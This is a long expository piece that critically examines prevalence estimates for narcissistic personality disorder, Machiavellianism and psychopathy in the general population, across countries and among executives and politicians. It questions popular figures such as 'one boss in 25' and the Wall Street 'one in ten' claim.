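Catherine Winsper and her colleagues pooled surveys from around the world in 2020 and estimated that 1.9% of people have NPD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 5.6%. For NESARC, the largest survey in their pool, they used the strict figure of 1.0%. This choice probably lowered the pooled estimate only slightly, though some critics think it made the estimate much too low. When surveys disagree this much, the usual pooling methods give a large survey only slightly more weight than a small one. If 15 to 20 surveys counted about equally, using 6.2% instead of 1.0% for NESARC would raise the average by only about 0.3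 percentage points.

*Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Gawda, 2026) cites a mean prevalence of 1.23% for the disorder in Western countries. Gawda found 39 relevant publications from the 1980s to 2025 and based her conclusions on the 16 that used large, representative samples and current diagnostic criteria. She concludes that the disorder is about equally common across cultures and, contrary to popular belief, has not become more common. However, only the United States has enough surveys to show a trend, so her conclusion about change over time applies only to that country.

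The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the individual surveys she lists. They put NPD at 0.8% in Oslo, 2.9% in Sweden and 3.5% in Germany, while a Polish study found NPD traits in 7.0% of people. A British survey of 626 people found no cases at all. If 1% of the British had NPD, a random sample of that size would contain about six cases, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 500. Chance is a poor explanation for such a gap, and differences in interviews and thresholds probably account for more of it than differences between the populations.

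Rates in prisons vary even more, from 0.1% in Egypt to 68.8% among 325 inmates in Kenya. Gawda cites an American figure of 7.8%, several times the rate outside prison. The gap between prisoners and the general population is more informative for NPD than for psychopathy, because three items on the PCL-R refer to crime and none of the nine symptoms of NPD does.

### Trait narcissism

Narcissism as a trait is a matter of degree, so it has an average and a spread rather than a prevalence. The Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) has 40 pairs of statements, and people get one point each time they pick the narcissistic statement. American student samples typically average around 15 to 17 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. A score of about 30 is therefore two standard deviations above average, but the NPI has no cutoff for a disorder.

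Most people who score high on narcissism questionnaires don't have narcissistic personality disorder (NPD). *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* compared several scales with interviews of 123 people, who averaged 2.9 psychiatric diagnoses each. The eleven with NPD scored higher than the others on every scale, but the scales shared only 9% to 25% of their variance with the diagnosis. On the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), the difference was 4.9 points, less than one standard deviation in a typical student sample.

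If the same difference holds in the general population, scores follow a bell curve and 1.9% of people have NPD, then about 10% of people with NPD would score at least 2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.3% of everyone else. Only about one high scorer in 13 would have the disorder, because so few people have it. This figure is rough, since it is based on only 11 patients.

### Why Machiavellianism has no prevalence

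Machiavellianism is not a diagnosis and has no agreed cut-off, so a statement such as "one person in ten is Machiavellian" has no factual basis unless the writer names a questionnaire and a threshold.

Researchers do have distributions of scores. On the Mach-IV, people rate 20 statements from 1 to 7, and the traditional scoring adds 20 points so that someone neutral on every statement gets 100. Ordinary samples tend to average somewhat below that. On the Short Dark Triad, where answers run from 1 to 5, samples typically average about 3 for Machiavellianism, a little less for narcissism and between 2 and 2.5 for psychopathy, with standard deviations of around 0.6. The Machiavellianism items are milder than the psychopathy items, and several describe a caution that many decent people would call common sense, so the higher average doesn't show that people are more Machiavellian than psychopathic.

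Many studies split their participants at the median score and call the upper half "high Machs". This is convenient for comparing two groups in an experiment, but it makes half of any sample high in Machiavellianism, however high or low the sample scores overall. A student with the same score might count as a high Mach at one university and a low Mach at another. Other researchers take the top quarter, or everyone more than 1 standard deviation above the average, which on a bell curve is 16%. These percentages result from the choice of cutoff, so they don't measure how common the trait is.

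Counting the answers to single questions doesn't solve the problem either. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler have published the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a 16-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor, or D, which they used in a 2024 study of political preferences. Two of the items mainly reflect Machiavellianism. On these, 14.5% of people strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information to use against others later, and 3.7% strongly disagreed that most people deserve respect. The same people answered both questions, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of question. Besides, an employee who is documenting a bully's behaviour has a good reason to agree with the first statement.

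### What people admit to

In a well-known result from the same data, 16.7% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Dark answer | Strongest form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| I would take one punch if someone I disliked got two | Agree | 7.7% | 21.1% |
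| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffer | Disagree | 3.8% | 11.4% |

These are raw percentages, without any weighting to make the participants resemble the population of their countries.

Some people may have been joking or not reading. Pollsters are used to a few per cent of respondents endorsing almost anything. If 4% of the sample agreed with the hell item as a joke, 13% of the rest still agreed. If 5% clicked at random, two in five of them would have agreed, along with 15.5% of the rest. Insincere answers at these rates can't account for most of the agreement, but they distort the rarest answers more. Random clicking by 5% of the sample would produce more than a quarter of the 3.6% who strongly disagreed that hurting people would make them uncomfortable.

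Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which raises the figures in the first two rows of the table and lowers those in the last two. This may partly explain why the first two are higher. By contrast, some people probably hide real malice in an anonymous survey out of shame, since few are proud of wanting others to suffer.

A sincere yes to the hell item is still hard to interpret. Respondents can take "some people" to mean murderers, torturers or abusive parents. Someone who doesn't believe in hell can agree without committing to anything, and many others will read the phrase as a figure of speech. The researchers who built the questionnaire put the item under a heading that covers resentment and making excuses for one's own amoral impulses, and don't class it as sadism.

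The table gives some reason to doubt the sadistic reading. While 16.7% of the sample agreed with the hell item, only 11.8% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. At least 4.9% of the sample, or nearly three in ten of those who agreed with the hell item, therefore wanted some people to suffer without denying that hurting anyone would trouble them. The true share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone in the second group was also in the first. These people sound more vengeful than cruel. Vengefulness is also fairly common in household surveys. In the German Socio-Economic Panel in 2021, about 12% of people agreed at least somewhat that they take revenge for serious wrongs.

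Even a faithful translation can also change a question, because a word like "hell" means something different to a devout Catholic, a Swedish atheist and a Buddhist. To compare levels of a trait across languages, researchers need scalar equivalence, meaning that people with the same amount of the trait get the same score whichever version they fill in. Even established questionnaires can lack it. Gawda describes a study of 1,750 people in Burkina Faso in which the French and Mooré versions of a standard personality-disorder questionnaire did not reach scalar equivalence, and the researchers warned readers not to interpret the average scores.

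A person's average over all 16 items is more informative than any one answer, because the effects of wording and mood partly cancel out. On DarkFactor.org, where anyone can take the test, about 3% of users average 4 out of 5 or higher, which means they generally agree with the dark statements and disagree with the kind ones. Although the samples differ, the contrast with the 16.7% suggests that far fewer people endorse dark statements consistently than endorse a single one.

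Random clicking can't explain the 3%, since someone who answers 16 items at random has about 3 chances in 1,000 of averaging 4 or more. Deliberate play-acting might explain some of it, since people come to the site by choice and some must be curious to see how villainous they can look. The site asks at the end whether to delete the answers, but this removes joke answers only if the person says yes. Self-selection could also bias the figure downwards, if callous people care less about learning what they are like. The 3% is a reasonable guess for the share of internet users who describe themselves in consistently dark terms, but it isn't a measured rate for any population.

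### Differences between countries

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) also used data from the website for a far larger study, *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*. They compared the D scores of 1.8 million people in 183 countries with conditions in those countries about two decades earlier, then repeated the analysis for 144,576 people in the 50 American states.

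*Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers combined figures on corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004 into one index for each country and state. They chose that period because many of the participants would have been growing up then. People in places with a worse index had higher D scores on average, and the relation was stronger among younger people and in individualistic societies. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* lists Indonesia and Mexico among the high scorers and Denmark and New Zealand among the low ones. Within the United States, Louisiana and Nevada scored high, and Utah and Vermont scored low. The university calls the relation moderate, whereas Dolan calls the effects small. People differ a great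 deal within every country, so where someone lives is a poor guide to their character.

The researchers' explanation is that people learn to put themselves first when they grow up where people benefit from cheating and nobody punishes it. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because corrupt and violent countries differ from peaceful ones in many other ways. The 20-year gap is meant to rule out the possibility that selfish citizens created the bad conditions, but it is only weak evidence against it, because most countries that were corrupt in 2000 had been corrupt for a long time. The researchers also don't know how long the participants had lived where they took the test.

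Differences in how people answer questionnaires could also produce part of the pattern. All the national averages lie below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so anything that draws answers towards the middle raises a country's average. Suppose careful participants in two countries both average 2.2, but 5% of participants in the first and 15% in the second answer carelessly and average 3. The national averages are then 2.24 and 2.32, although the careful participants scored the same. Cultures also differ in how willing people are to use the ends of a scale. On one reading of the study's chart, the countries with the highest averages include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are rich and have little violence. This objection applies less to the American results, which showed the same relation, because the states share a main language and much of a culture.

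PsyPost's *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* covers a separate study of the dark triad, in which conditions in nearby countries often predicted a country's own scores. If neighbours resemble one another, 183 countries provide much less independent evidence than 183 unrelated countries would. The 48-country study also complicates the idea that hardship breeds selfishness. Heavy disease burdens are usually found in poor countries, but it raises the possibility that manipulative behaviour is less common where disease is widespread, because people there depend on group cohesion to survive.

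The study gives reason to be cautious about applying prevalence estimates from Western democracies to other countries, but none of this research gives a rate of psychopathy or any other condition by country. One British newspaper reported the American results as a list of the states where psychopaths are most likely to live, although the participants had filled in a short questionnaire on D and nobody had assessed them for psychopathy.

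### Why the rates cannot be added

Someone who wants to know how many people have at least one of these conditions may be tempted to add the rates. But the same person can have several, and simple addition counts that person more than once. For two conditions the correct formula is:

share with at least one = rate of the first + rate of the second − share with both

Psychopathy and NPD overlap, since both involve grandiosity, exploiting others and a lack of empathy. No large survey of the general population has measured how many people have both. However, the share of people with at least one must be between the higher of the two rates, if everyone with the rarer condition also has the more common one, and the sum of the two rates, if nobody has both.

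If 1.2% of people have psychopathy (the pooled figure from the PCL-R family) and 1.9% have NPD, then between 1.9% and 3.1% have at least one of the two, depending on how much they overlap. With the looser figures of 4.5% and 6.2%, the range is 6.2% to 10.7%. The middle column of the table gives the share if each condition is the upper end of a trait that follows a bell curve and the two traits correlate at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

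| Rates used | Complete overlap | Correlation of 0.5 | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% and 1.9% | 1.9% | about 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 4.5% and 6.2% | 6.2% | about 9.4% | 10.7% |

The middle column is closer to the sum than one might expect because most people who are extreme in one trait are not extreme in the other, even when the two traits are fairly strongly correlated. Double counting is therefore a smaller error than it seems, unless shared symptoms make the overlap much larger than this model assumes. Switching from strict to loose definitions matters far more, since it triples the result in every column.

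Each person has only one D score, so using it avoids double counting, but it needs a cut-off like any other continuous score. Machiavellianism makes adding up the rates for separate traits even less reliable. If a writer counts everyone more than 1 standard deviation above the average as Machiavellian, which is 16% of people on a bell curve, and combines them with the strict rates for narcissism and psychopathy, the share of people with "at least one dark trait" comes to between 16% and 19%. Nearly all of that share comes from the cut-off chosen for Machiavellianism.

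## Are business executives more often psychopathic or narcissistic?

Business executives may be psychopathic more often than other people, but researchers have not assessed a representative sample of them, so the true rate is unknown. News stories repeat three figures: one boss in 25, one boss in five, and one Wall Street employee in ten. The evidence behind these figures varies greatly in quality, and the Wall Street figure has no known source.

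### One boss in 25

Of the three figures, only the one from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is based on the PCL-R. Paul Babiak scored 203 people at seven US companies where he was a consultant. The companies had picked them for management development programmes, which train promising staff for more senior jobs. Their average age was 46, and 78% were men. Only 21 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents. Another 51 were vice-presidents, 41 were directors, 42 were managers or supervisors, and 45 were professionals or salespeople who managed nobody. *Study: 1 in 25 Business Leaders May Be Psychopaths*, by the health writer Maia Szalavitz, called this group "bosses".

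Four fifths of the 203 people scored between 0 and 3 out of 40, and the average was 3.6. Nine (4.4%) scored 25 or more, and eight of them (3.9% of the sample) scored 30 or more, the usual cut-off for psychopathy. The famous "one in 25" figure comes from these eight people. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

Babiak and colleagues multiplied the group's scores by 24/40 to convert them to the screening version's 24-point scale, then compared them with scores from Neumann and Hare's community sample of ordinary American adults.

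| | Corporate sample (203 people) | Community sample (514 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 24 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 13 or more | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 18 or more | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The average corporate participant was slightly less psychopathic than the average American in the comparison group, but high scorers were more common. A few people account for much of the corporate average. The nine who scored 25 or more, under 5% of the group, earned at least 37% of all the points that Babiak gave. (A score of 30 converts to exactly 18, so the last row should show the same eight people, or 3.9%. Babiak and colleagues don't explain why it shows 3.0%, which is six people.)

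Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the last row. If both groups had the same true rate, six or more of the seven people who reached the cut-off would fall in the smaller group less than once in 300 tries. However, some of the gap could come from differences in how the raters worked. Babiak had watched his participants at work, in some cases for up to two years, and had talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, while raters in community studies have little beyond an interview. A rater who knew that much about ordinary adults might also find more psychopaths among them.

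Babiak was also the only rater. He discussed some scores with Hare, but nobody else scored the participants independently. It is somewhat concerning that eight people scored 30 or more but only one scored between 25 and 29. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, people should become scarcer as scores rise, so the lower band should hold at least as many people as the higher one. If the nine people were equally likely to fall in either band, the chance of finding one or none in the lower band would be about 2%. A halo effect could produce such a gap, because a rater who has come to see someone as a psychopath may give that person higher scores on every item. Babiak and colleagues present the close agreement between items (an average correlation of 0.59) as evidence of reliability, but a halo effect would also make the items agree.

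### Two missing items

Babiak left out the items on revoked parole and on the variety of a person's crimes because they did not apply to people in these jobs. He multiplied the total for the other 18 items by 20/18 to put it on the usual 40-point scale. The PCL-R manual allows this, but it makes the cut-off of 30 easier to reach, because a person needed only 27 of the 36 available points.

If Babiak had kept the two items and given everyone a zero on them for a clean record, only three of the eight people above the cut-off would have reached 30, and the rate would have been 1.5% instead of 3.9%. Those three had scaled scores of 34, 33 and 33, which were 31, 30 and 30 points before scaling, when the other five had 27 to 29. Neither rate is the correct one. Scaling assumes that these people would have scored as high on the missing items as on the rest, while giving a zero counts a clean record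 as evidence of good character, though the person may just never have been caught.

Each of the eight high scorers must have earned at least 11 of the 20 points available for traits such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility, living off others and bad behaviour in childhood, because at most 16 of their points could come from the interpersonal and emotional items. They were therefore not simply cold and charming people with orderly lives. The study therefore probably overestimates how many managers have the full syndrome, and like other checklist studies it misses disciplined manipulators.

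### Trainees and chief executives

The 203 people do not represent managers in general. Their companies had selected them, and those companies were unusual in letting an outsider study their staff. Each company knew that Babiak was interested in "problematic or dysfunctional employee behavior", and part of his work was to help teams whose morale was falling, so companies with difficult managers may have been more likely to hire him. Babiak and Hare also had a stake in the subject, since they were about to publish a screening test for businesses, and the paper recommends tests of this kind. Babiak and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and leave the question of whether the results hold elsewhere to later research.

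The study does not support claims about chief executives. Scores had almost no correlation with rank and were unrelated to whether a company considered someone a "high potential" candidate. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one in another management post. Four of the nine were therefore known to be directors or above, compared with 56% of the whole sample. Fradera (2013), in *Workplace psychopathy*, a digest of a research review, nevertheless reports that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Babiak and colleagues encourage this reading by writing in their conclusion that most of the high scorers held "high-ranking executive positions".

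None of the seven was a chief executive or president, but that isn't evidence that chief executives are less psychopathic. If 4% of chief executives were psychopaths, a group of 21 would contain none 42% of the time. Even at 10%, it would contain none about one time in nine.

In another study, described by WU Vienna, researchers applied the PCL-R to six publicly named chief executives, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. Courts had convicted all of them except Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. The researchers picked these men because their companies had collapsed or become notorious, so their scores cannot show how common psychopathy is among chief executives.

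### How colleagues saw the high scorers

Babiak and colleagues also compared the PCL-R scores with the seven companies' own ratings of many participants. Some were 360-degree assessments, in which five to ten people who work with the participant rate them anonymously. Others were performance appraisals, usually by the participant's immediate boss.

| Rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
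| Communication skills | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Colleagues rated people with higher psychopathy scores as better communicators and strategic thinkers, but as worse managers and much worse team players, and their bosses rated their results lower. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy is linked more to how well people present themselves than to how well they perform. The nine highest scorers fit this pattern only in part. Colleagues rated them above the rest on communication but below on everything else, including creativity and strategic thinking.

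The negative correlations are probably too strong. Babiak based his PCL-R scores partly on conversations with each participant's bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and people in the same positions supplied the companies' ratings. He collected the two sets of data separately, but someone who complained to him about a selfish colleague may well have also given that colleague a low mark for teamwork. A correlation of −0.71 would then partly reflect the same opinion counted twice. This doesn't explain the positive correlations, which are smaller but more surprising, because a colleague with a grudge would be unlikely to praise the person's communication skills.

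### One boss in five

In September 2016 newspapers reported that psychopaths were as common among executives as among prisoners. The Independent wrote that around one in five corporate bosses were psychopaths. It based this on research by Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist at Bond University in Australia, who had found "clinically significant" psychopathic traits in 21% of 261 corporate professionals. According to ZME Science, the professionals held senior jobs in supply chain management in the United States, buying materials and organising their transport, although the same article applies the one-in-five figure to chief executives.

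The figure comes from research to develop a questionnaire for employers, the Corporate Personality Inventory. *Problem personalities in the workplace*, a 2017 book chapter by Fritzon, Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, describes how it was constructed. The participants rated themselves on existing questionnaires, including the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and one that detects attempts to make a good impression. No trained rater scored them on the PCL-R, which is the source of the rates for prisoners, so the comparison with prisoners is meaningless. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory also gives points for fearless dominance, its disputed boldness component, on which senior professionals are likely to score high whether or not they are callous.

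On a questionnaire, "clinically significant" usually means that a score is some distance above a reference group's average, not that the person has been diagnosed. What 21% implies depends on that distance. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the supply-chain professionals would need to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the reference group, on average, for 21% of them to reach it. With a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, they would need to score about 1.2 higher. The first difference is substantial and the second is very large, but either could come largely from boldness.

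In June 2017, the journal *Crime Psychology Review* retracted a review article that repeated the one-in-five figure, not the study that the figure came from. Some writers now dismiss the figure because they confuse the two. Discover's *Inside the Brain of Your Psychopathic Boss*, for example, tells readers that the study has been retracted and that the true rate is probably lower. The review article, by Katarina Fritzon and Brooks, had appeared in September 2016. According to Retraction Watch (2018), a website that investigates withdrawn papers, a doctoral student at another university noticed that some of its sentences resembled a passage in her thesis, which Fritzon had examined earlier in 2016. Fritzon said that pages from this thesis and from Brooks's draft had become mixed up on her desk or in the print room, and that she had paraphrased the wrong student by mistake. Bond University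 investigated and recommended the retraction.

The passage reviewed an existing theory, so by Fritzon's account the retraction had nothing to do with the 261 professionals or their scores. Fritzon's account is the only detailed one, because the journal's notice gives no reason beyond a request from the authors and their university, and Bond did not comment. The good reasons to doubt the 21% figure are the questionnaire, the cut-off and the sample.

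Simon Croom, another co-author of the chapter, wrote in *Fortune* in 2021 that 12% of senior corporate leaders display "a range of psychopathic traits", which is a much looser description than a score above a PCL-R cut-off. Big Think combined this with a figure of 3.5% from Hare and concluded that psychopaths are about 3.5 to 12 times more common in corporate management than in the general population. This range comes from dividing results from different instruments by Hare's round estimate of 1% for the general population. The same method would imply that psychopaths are 12 times as common among Canadian students as in the general population, since Love and Holder's lenient rule classified 12% of Canadian students as psychopaths.

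### One in ten on Wall Street

The claim about Wall Street first appeared in *The Financial Psychopath Next Door* (2012), an article about rogue traders that Sherree DeCovny wrote for investment professionals in CFA Magazine. The article put the rate of psychopathy at 1% in the general population and 10% in the financial services industry, and attributed these figures to "studies conducted by" Robert Hare without naming any. Much of it is about compulsive gambling, which is a different problem, and it calls people "financial psychopaths" based on interviews with psychologists who advise or treat traders.

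Columbia Journalism Review's *A game of telephone fools the Times* (2012) traced how the number spread. Business Insider and the Huffington Post summarised the article, and The Week then summarised their summaries in *Why is Wall Street full of psychopaths?*, which presented the number as DeCovny's own estimate. In May 2012 the essayist William Deresiewicz opened a *New York Times* opinion piece with the number, attributing it to "a recent study".

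John Grohol, who edited the website Psych Central, had asked Hare about the 10% figure more than two months earlier. Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*, a correction of the site's own story, reprints the answer. Hare wrote that he didn't know who had come up with the figure, but that it wasn't him or his colleagues. He added that even the 4% from the study with Babiak could not be generalised to managers, chief executives or the financial services industry.

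TheBlaze's *NY Times Forced to Correct Error-Riddled 'Wall Street Psychopaths' Op-Ed* (2012) reported that the *Times* rewrote the essay's opening online and added a correction, which it printed on 20 May. In the correction, the *Times* replaced the 10% with Babiak's 4% and explained that the sample was not representative. The essay still opened with the 4%, although that figure described trainees from seven companies, not Wall Street. The *CFA Magazine* article remains online with the original claim.

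Stronger claims about finance have since appeared in academic journals. The abstract of *Fraud and corporate psychopaths* refers to "strong evidence" that corporate psychopaths are a dominant force at senior levels in financial organisations. If this means psychopaths are common there, none of the three popular figures supports it, because none comes from a sample of finance workers. The rate might be higher in finance than elsewhere, since the work offers large rewards for risk and persuasion, but this hypothesis still needs testing.

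### The pooled figure for organisations

The 12.9% psychopathy rate that *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* gives for people who work in organisations is uncertain, even though it comes from a meta-analysis. It is based on three studies with only 668 people in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. The researchers advise caution. Two of the studies are those of Babiak's 203 trainees and the 261 supply-chain professionals, and the third apparently covered 204 advertising workers.

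The contribution of the 21% study is easy to remove. If 12.9% of 668 people are psychopaths, that makes about 86 people, and 21% of 261 makes about 55. Taking them out leaves 31 of 407:

(0.129 × 668 − 0.21 × 261) / (668 − 261) ≈ 7.7%

The meta-analysis transformed the percentages before averaging them, so that rates near zero would not distort the result. Dropping one study cuts the pooled rate by about a third, to between 8% and 9% (8.6% with a similar transformation).

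This lower figure is no better as an estimate for executives. It averages Babiak's 4% with the rate for the third sample, which must be between 11% and 15% to produce that result. The third sample was not assessed with the PCL-R either, so the only PCL-R rate is Babiak's 4%, which has its own problems.

The meta-analysis found significantly higher rates of psychopathy in organisations than in other samples, even after adjusting for the type of instrument. But the organisational group contained only three studies, one using the PCL-R and two using other instruments, which provided very little data for separating the effect of working in a company from the effect of the instrument. The three samples also differ in profession, and two consist of people in jobs that reward persuasion or hard bargaining.

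### Surveys by occupation

Headlines such as "CEO is the profession with the most psychopaths" come from a different kind of study, an online survey that the British psychologist Kevin Dutton ran for his 2012 book *The Wisdom of Psychopaths*. About 5,400 people filled in the Levenson questionnaire and gave their occupation. The meta-analysis, which mentions the survey only as background, lists the ten occupations with the highest levels of psychopathic traits in Britain: chief executives, lawyers, people in radio and television, salespeople, surgeons, journalists, priests, police officers, chefs and civil servants. Among the ten lowest were nurses, therapists, teachers, charity workers, doctors and accountants.

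The list compares trait levels across occupations and doesn't count psychopaths, so the top occupation might contain no one above a clinical cut-off. Some of the order also looks unreliable. Surgeons are in the top ten and doctors in the bottom ten, although every surgeon is a doctor. Accountants, who might be expected to resemble other people in finance, are near the bottom. With thousands of possible jobs and 5,400 participants, some occupations must have had very few members, and a small group's average can be very high or low by chance.

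Scott Lilienfeld, Dutton and their colleagues published an analysis in 2014 of 3,388 valid responses to a short version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The sample was smaller than in Dutton's survey, but the researchers compared broad groups instead of single occupations, so their results are less likely to be due to chance. Managers scored higher than non-managers, and people in dangerous jobs, such as police officers, firefighters, soldiers and miners, scored higher than people in safe ones. This pattern fits boldness at least as well as callousness, because people score higher on the inventory if they stay calm in danger, as firefighters need to do.

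Neither survey can be used to estimate prevalence, because the participants chose to take part. People who take a psychopathy test online are curious about psychopathy, and perhaps about whether they have it. If ambitious managers are especially curious, or callous ones especially proud of the trait, the managers surveyed will differ from other managers, and a larger sample would not correct the bias.

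The researchers also had to trust what people said about their jobs. "Chief executive" can mean the head of a bank or a person who has registered a company with no employees. Some people may also claim the title falsely, for fun or out of vanity. Suppose a survey of 5,400 people included 50 real chief executives, and 1% of the other participants falsely claimed the title. The 53 or 54 false chief executives would outnumber the real ones. People who exaggerate their position may also be more grandiose and deceitful than average, and those who are playing a villain will choose both the job and the answers to fit. This error would distort the results most for rare and prestigious occupations, since a few false claims would hardly change the average for a common job such as nursing.

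Better sampling might still confirm that managers have somewhat higher psychopathy scores. Marcus Credé, who helped pool studies of leadership and psychopathy, said in ScienceBlog's *No, we’re not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but he found no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

### Narcissism among chief executives

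There is even less evidence on how many executives are narcissists. Fradera mentions a study in which a small group of executives scored higher on some scales than larger groups of psychiatric patients and offenders. The study often comes up in discussions of corporate psychopathy, but the scales were designed to measure other traits, including narcissism, and researchers had not validated the questionnaire well. Comparing executives with patients and offenders also doesn't show how executives differ from ordinary employees.

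Chief executives of large companies rarely agree to take personality tests, let alone psychiatric interviews, so management researchers have looked for signs of narcissism in public records. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick introduced the best-known method in 2007, in a study of 111 chief executives in the American computer industry. They looked at how large the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report and whether anyone else was in the photograph, how prominently press releases mentioned the chief executive, and how often he or she said "I" rather than "we" in interviews. They also compared the chief executive's pay with that of the second-highest-paid executive, on the theory that a narcissist would want a wide gap.

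These indicators have different units, so researchers have to standardise them before combining them. They subtract the average of the sample from each person's value and divide by the standard deviation:

standardised value = (person's value − sample average) / standard deviation

If chief executives in a sample earn 1.8 times as much as their deputies on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, one who earns 2.5 times as much gets a value of 1.4 for pay. The researchers then average each person's values across all the indicators. The resulting scores rank executives within the sample, and their average is always zero. If every company doubled the size of its chief executive's photograph and widened the pay gap by the same amount, nobody's score would change. A finding that "narcissistic CEOs" make more acquisitions is therefore about chief executives who score higher than others in the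 same sample. The scores don't show whether these executives are more or less narcissistic than the public.

The indicators can also reflect things other than personality. A board may pay a chief executive far more than the deputies to make the deputies compete for the job, or because another company has made the executive an offer. A public relations department may choose the photograph. Combining several indicators reduces these errors, since a modest executive is unlikely to have both a large pay gap and a full-page portrait by chance. But errors can remain when a single cause, such as a weak board or a company that markets itself through a famous founder, affects several indicators at once.

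The British Psychological Society describes a study in which Dacher Keltner and his colleagues analysed video recordings of hedge fund managers answering questions. They treated flashy clothes, coy looks and frequent use of "I" as signs of narcissism, a dominant posture and jaw position as signs of Machiavellianism, and erratic emotional expression as a sign of psychopathy. It is doubtful that these signs reveal lasting traits, especially psychopathy, because a nervous or badly prepared speaker can also seem erratic. A manager trying to attract investors also has good reasons to dress expensively and take personal credit.

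Video ratings are more useful than the older index for measuring prevalence because researchers can apply them to the general public. The older index requires an annual report with the person's photograph in it and a deputy whose pay can be compared with theirs, and most people have neither. Researchers could film nurses, accountants and chief executives answering the same questions, and ask raters who don't know anyone's job to score them all on one scale. This would show only whether chief executives seem more narcissistic on average. Clinicians would still have to interview them to count how many have narcissistic personality disorder.

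## Are politicians higher in these traits?

Nobody knows what share of politicians are psychopaths, because no published study appears to have given a sample of serving politicians a clinical interview for psychopathy. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found 40 English-language studies of dark traits in real politicians since 2002. In 32 of them, at least some of the data came from experts or voters who rated politicians from a distance. Politicians themselves took part in only seven, all by filling in questionnaires. The search left out books and work in other languages, so it could have missed an interview study, but later researchers would probably have cited one.

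The gap is unlikely to close soon, because a politician has much to lose from a high PCL-R score and little to gain from a low one. The Goldwater Rule also forbids members of the American Psychiatric Association to comment on someone's mental health without an examination or consent. The association adopted the rule after *Fact* magazine published psychiatrists' opinions of Barry Goldwater during his 1964 presidential campaign.

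Researchers have therefore relied on questionnaires, ratings and recordings of speeches. These methods let them compare politicians' average scores with another group's, or rank politicians against one another, but not count how many would reach a clinical cut-off.

### Candidates' answers about themselves

Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?*, surveyed candidates after six German state elections in 2021 and 2022. They contacted 3,842 people, 43.5% took part, and 1,632 remained after the researchers removed those who had rushed through the questions. Politicians rarely have the patience for long questionnaires, so the researchers used a six-item scale based on the idea of the Dark Factor. Candidates rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had been willing to suffer a little to punish someone who deserved it, that it is wise to keep information to use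 against people later, that some things are best hidden to protect one's reputation, that they insist on the respect they deserve, that they want their rivals to fail, and that people who mess with them regret it.

The candidates' average score was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.70. Maier and colleagues compared this with German students' scores on three longer Dark Factor questionnaires, reported in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality in German* (Bader, Horsten and colleagues, 2022). The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher. If both groups had answered the same questions, that would be a large difference, of 0.7 to 1 standard deviations. If scores also followed a bell curve, 10% to 16% of candidates would exceed a cut-off that only 2.3% of students exceed.

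But the two groups answered different questions. Maier, Oschatz and colleagues write in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)* that the short scale contains "not too extremely worded" items, which suits politicians but also makes agreement easier. If only three of the six items draw answers one point higher than a typical item on the longer questionnaires, the average rises by half a point, which is most of the reported gap. Agreeing with an item always raises the score on the short scale, whereas the longer questionnaires also include kind statements, so people who tend to agree with everything gain points only on the short scale. One item, about wanting one's rivals to fail, also has a different meaning for candidates, because in an election that is the same as wanting to win.

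Using students as the comparison group is a smaller problem than it seems. The candidates were 45 years old on average, and dark traits decline with age. In the German data, scores fell by 0.005 to 0.007 points per year, so a candidate 20 years older than a student should score 0.10 to 0.14 points lower. The age gap therefore makes the candidates look slightly better than they would next to people their own age. Sex also explains little of the difference between the groups, since women scored only 0.09 points below men.

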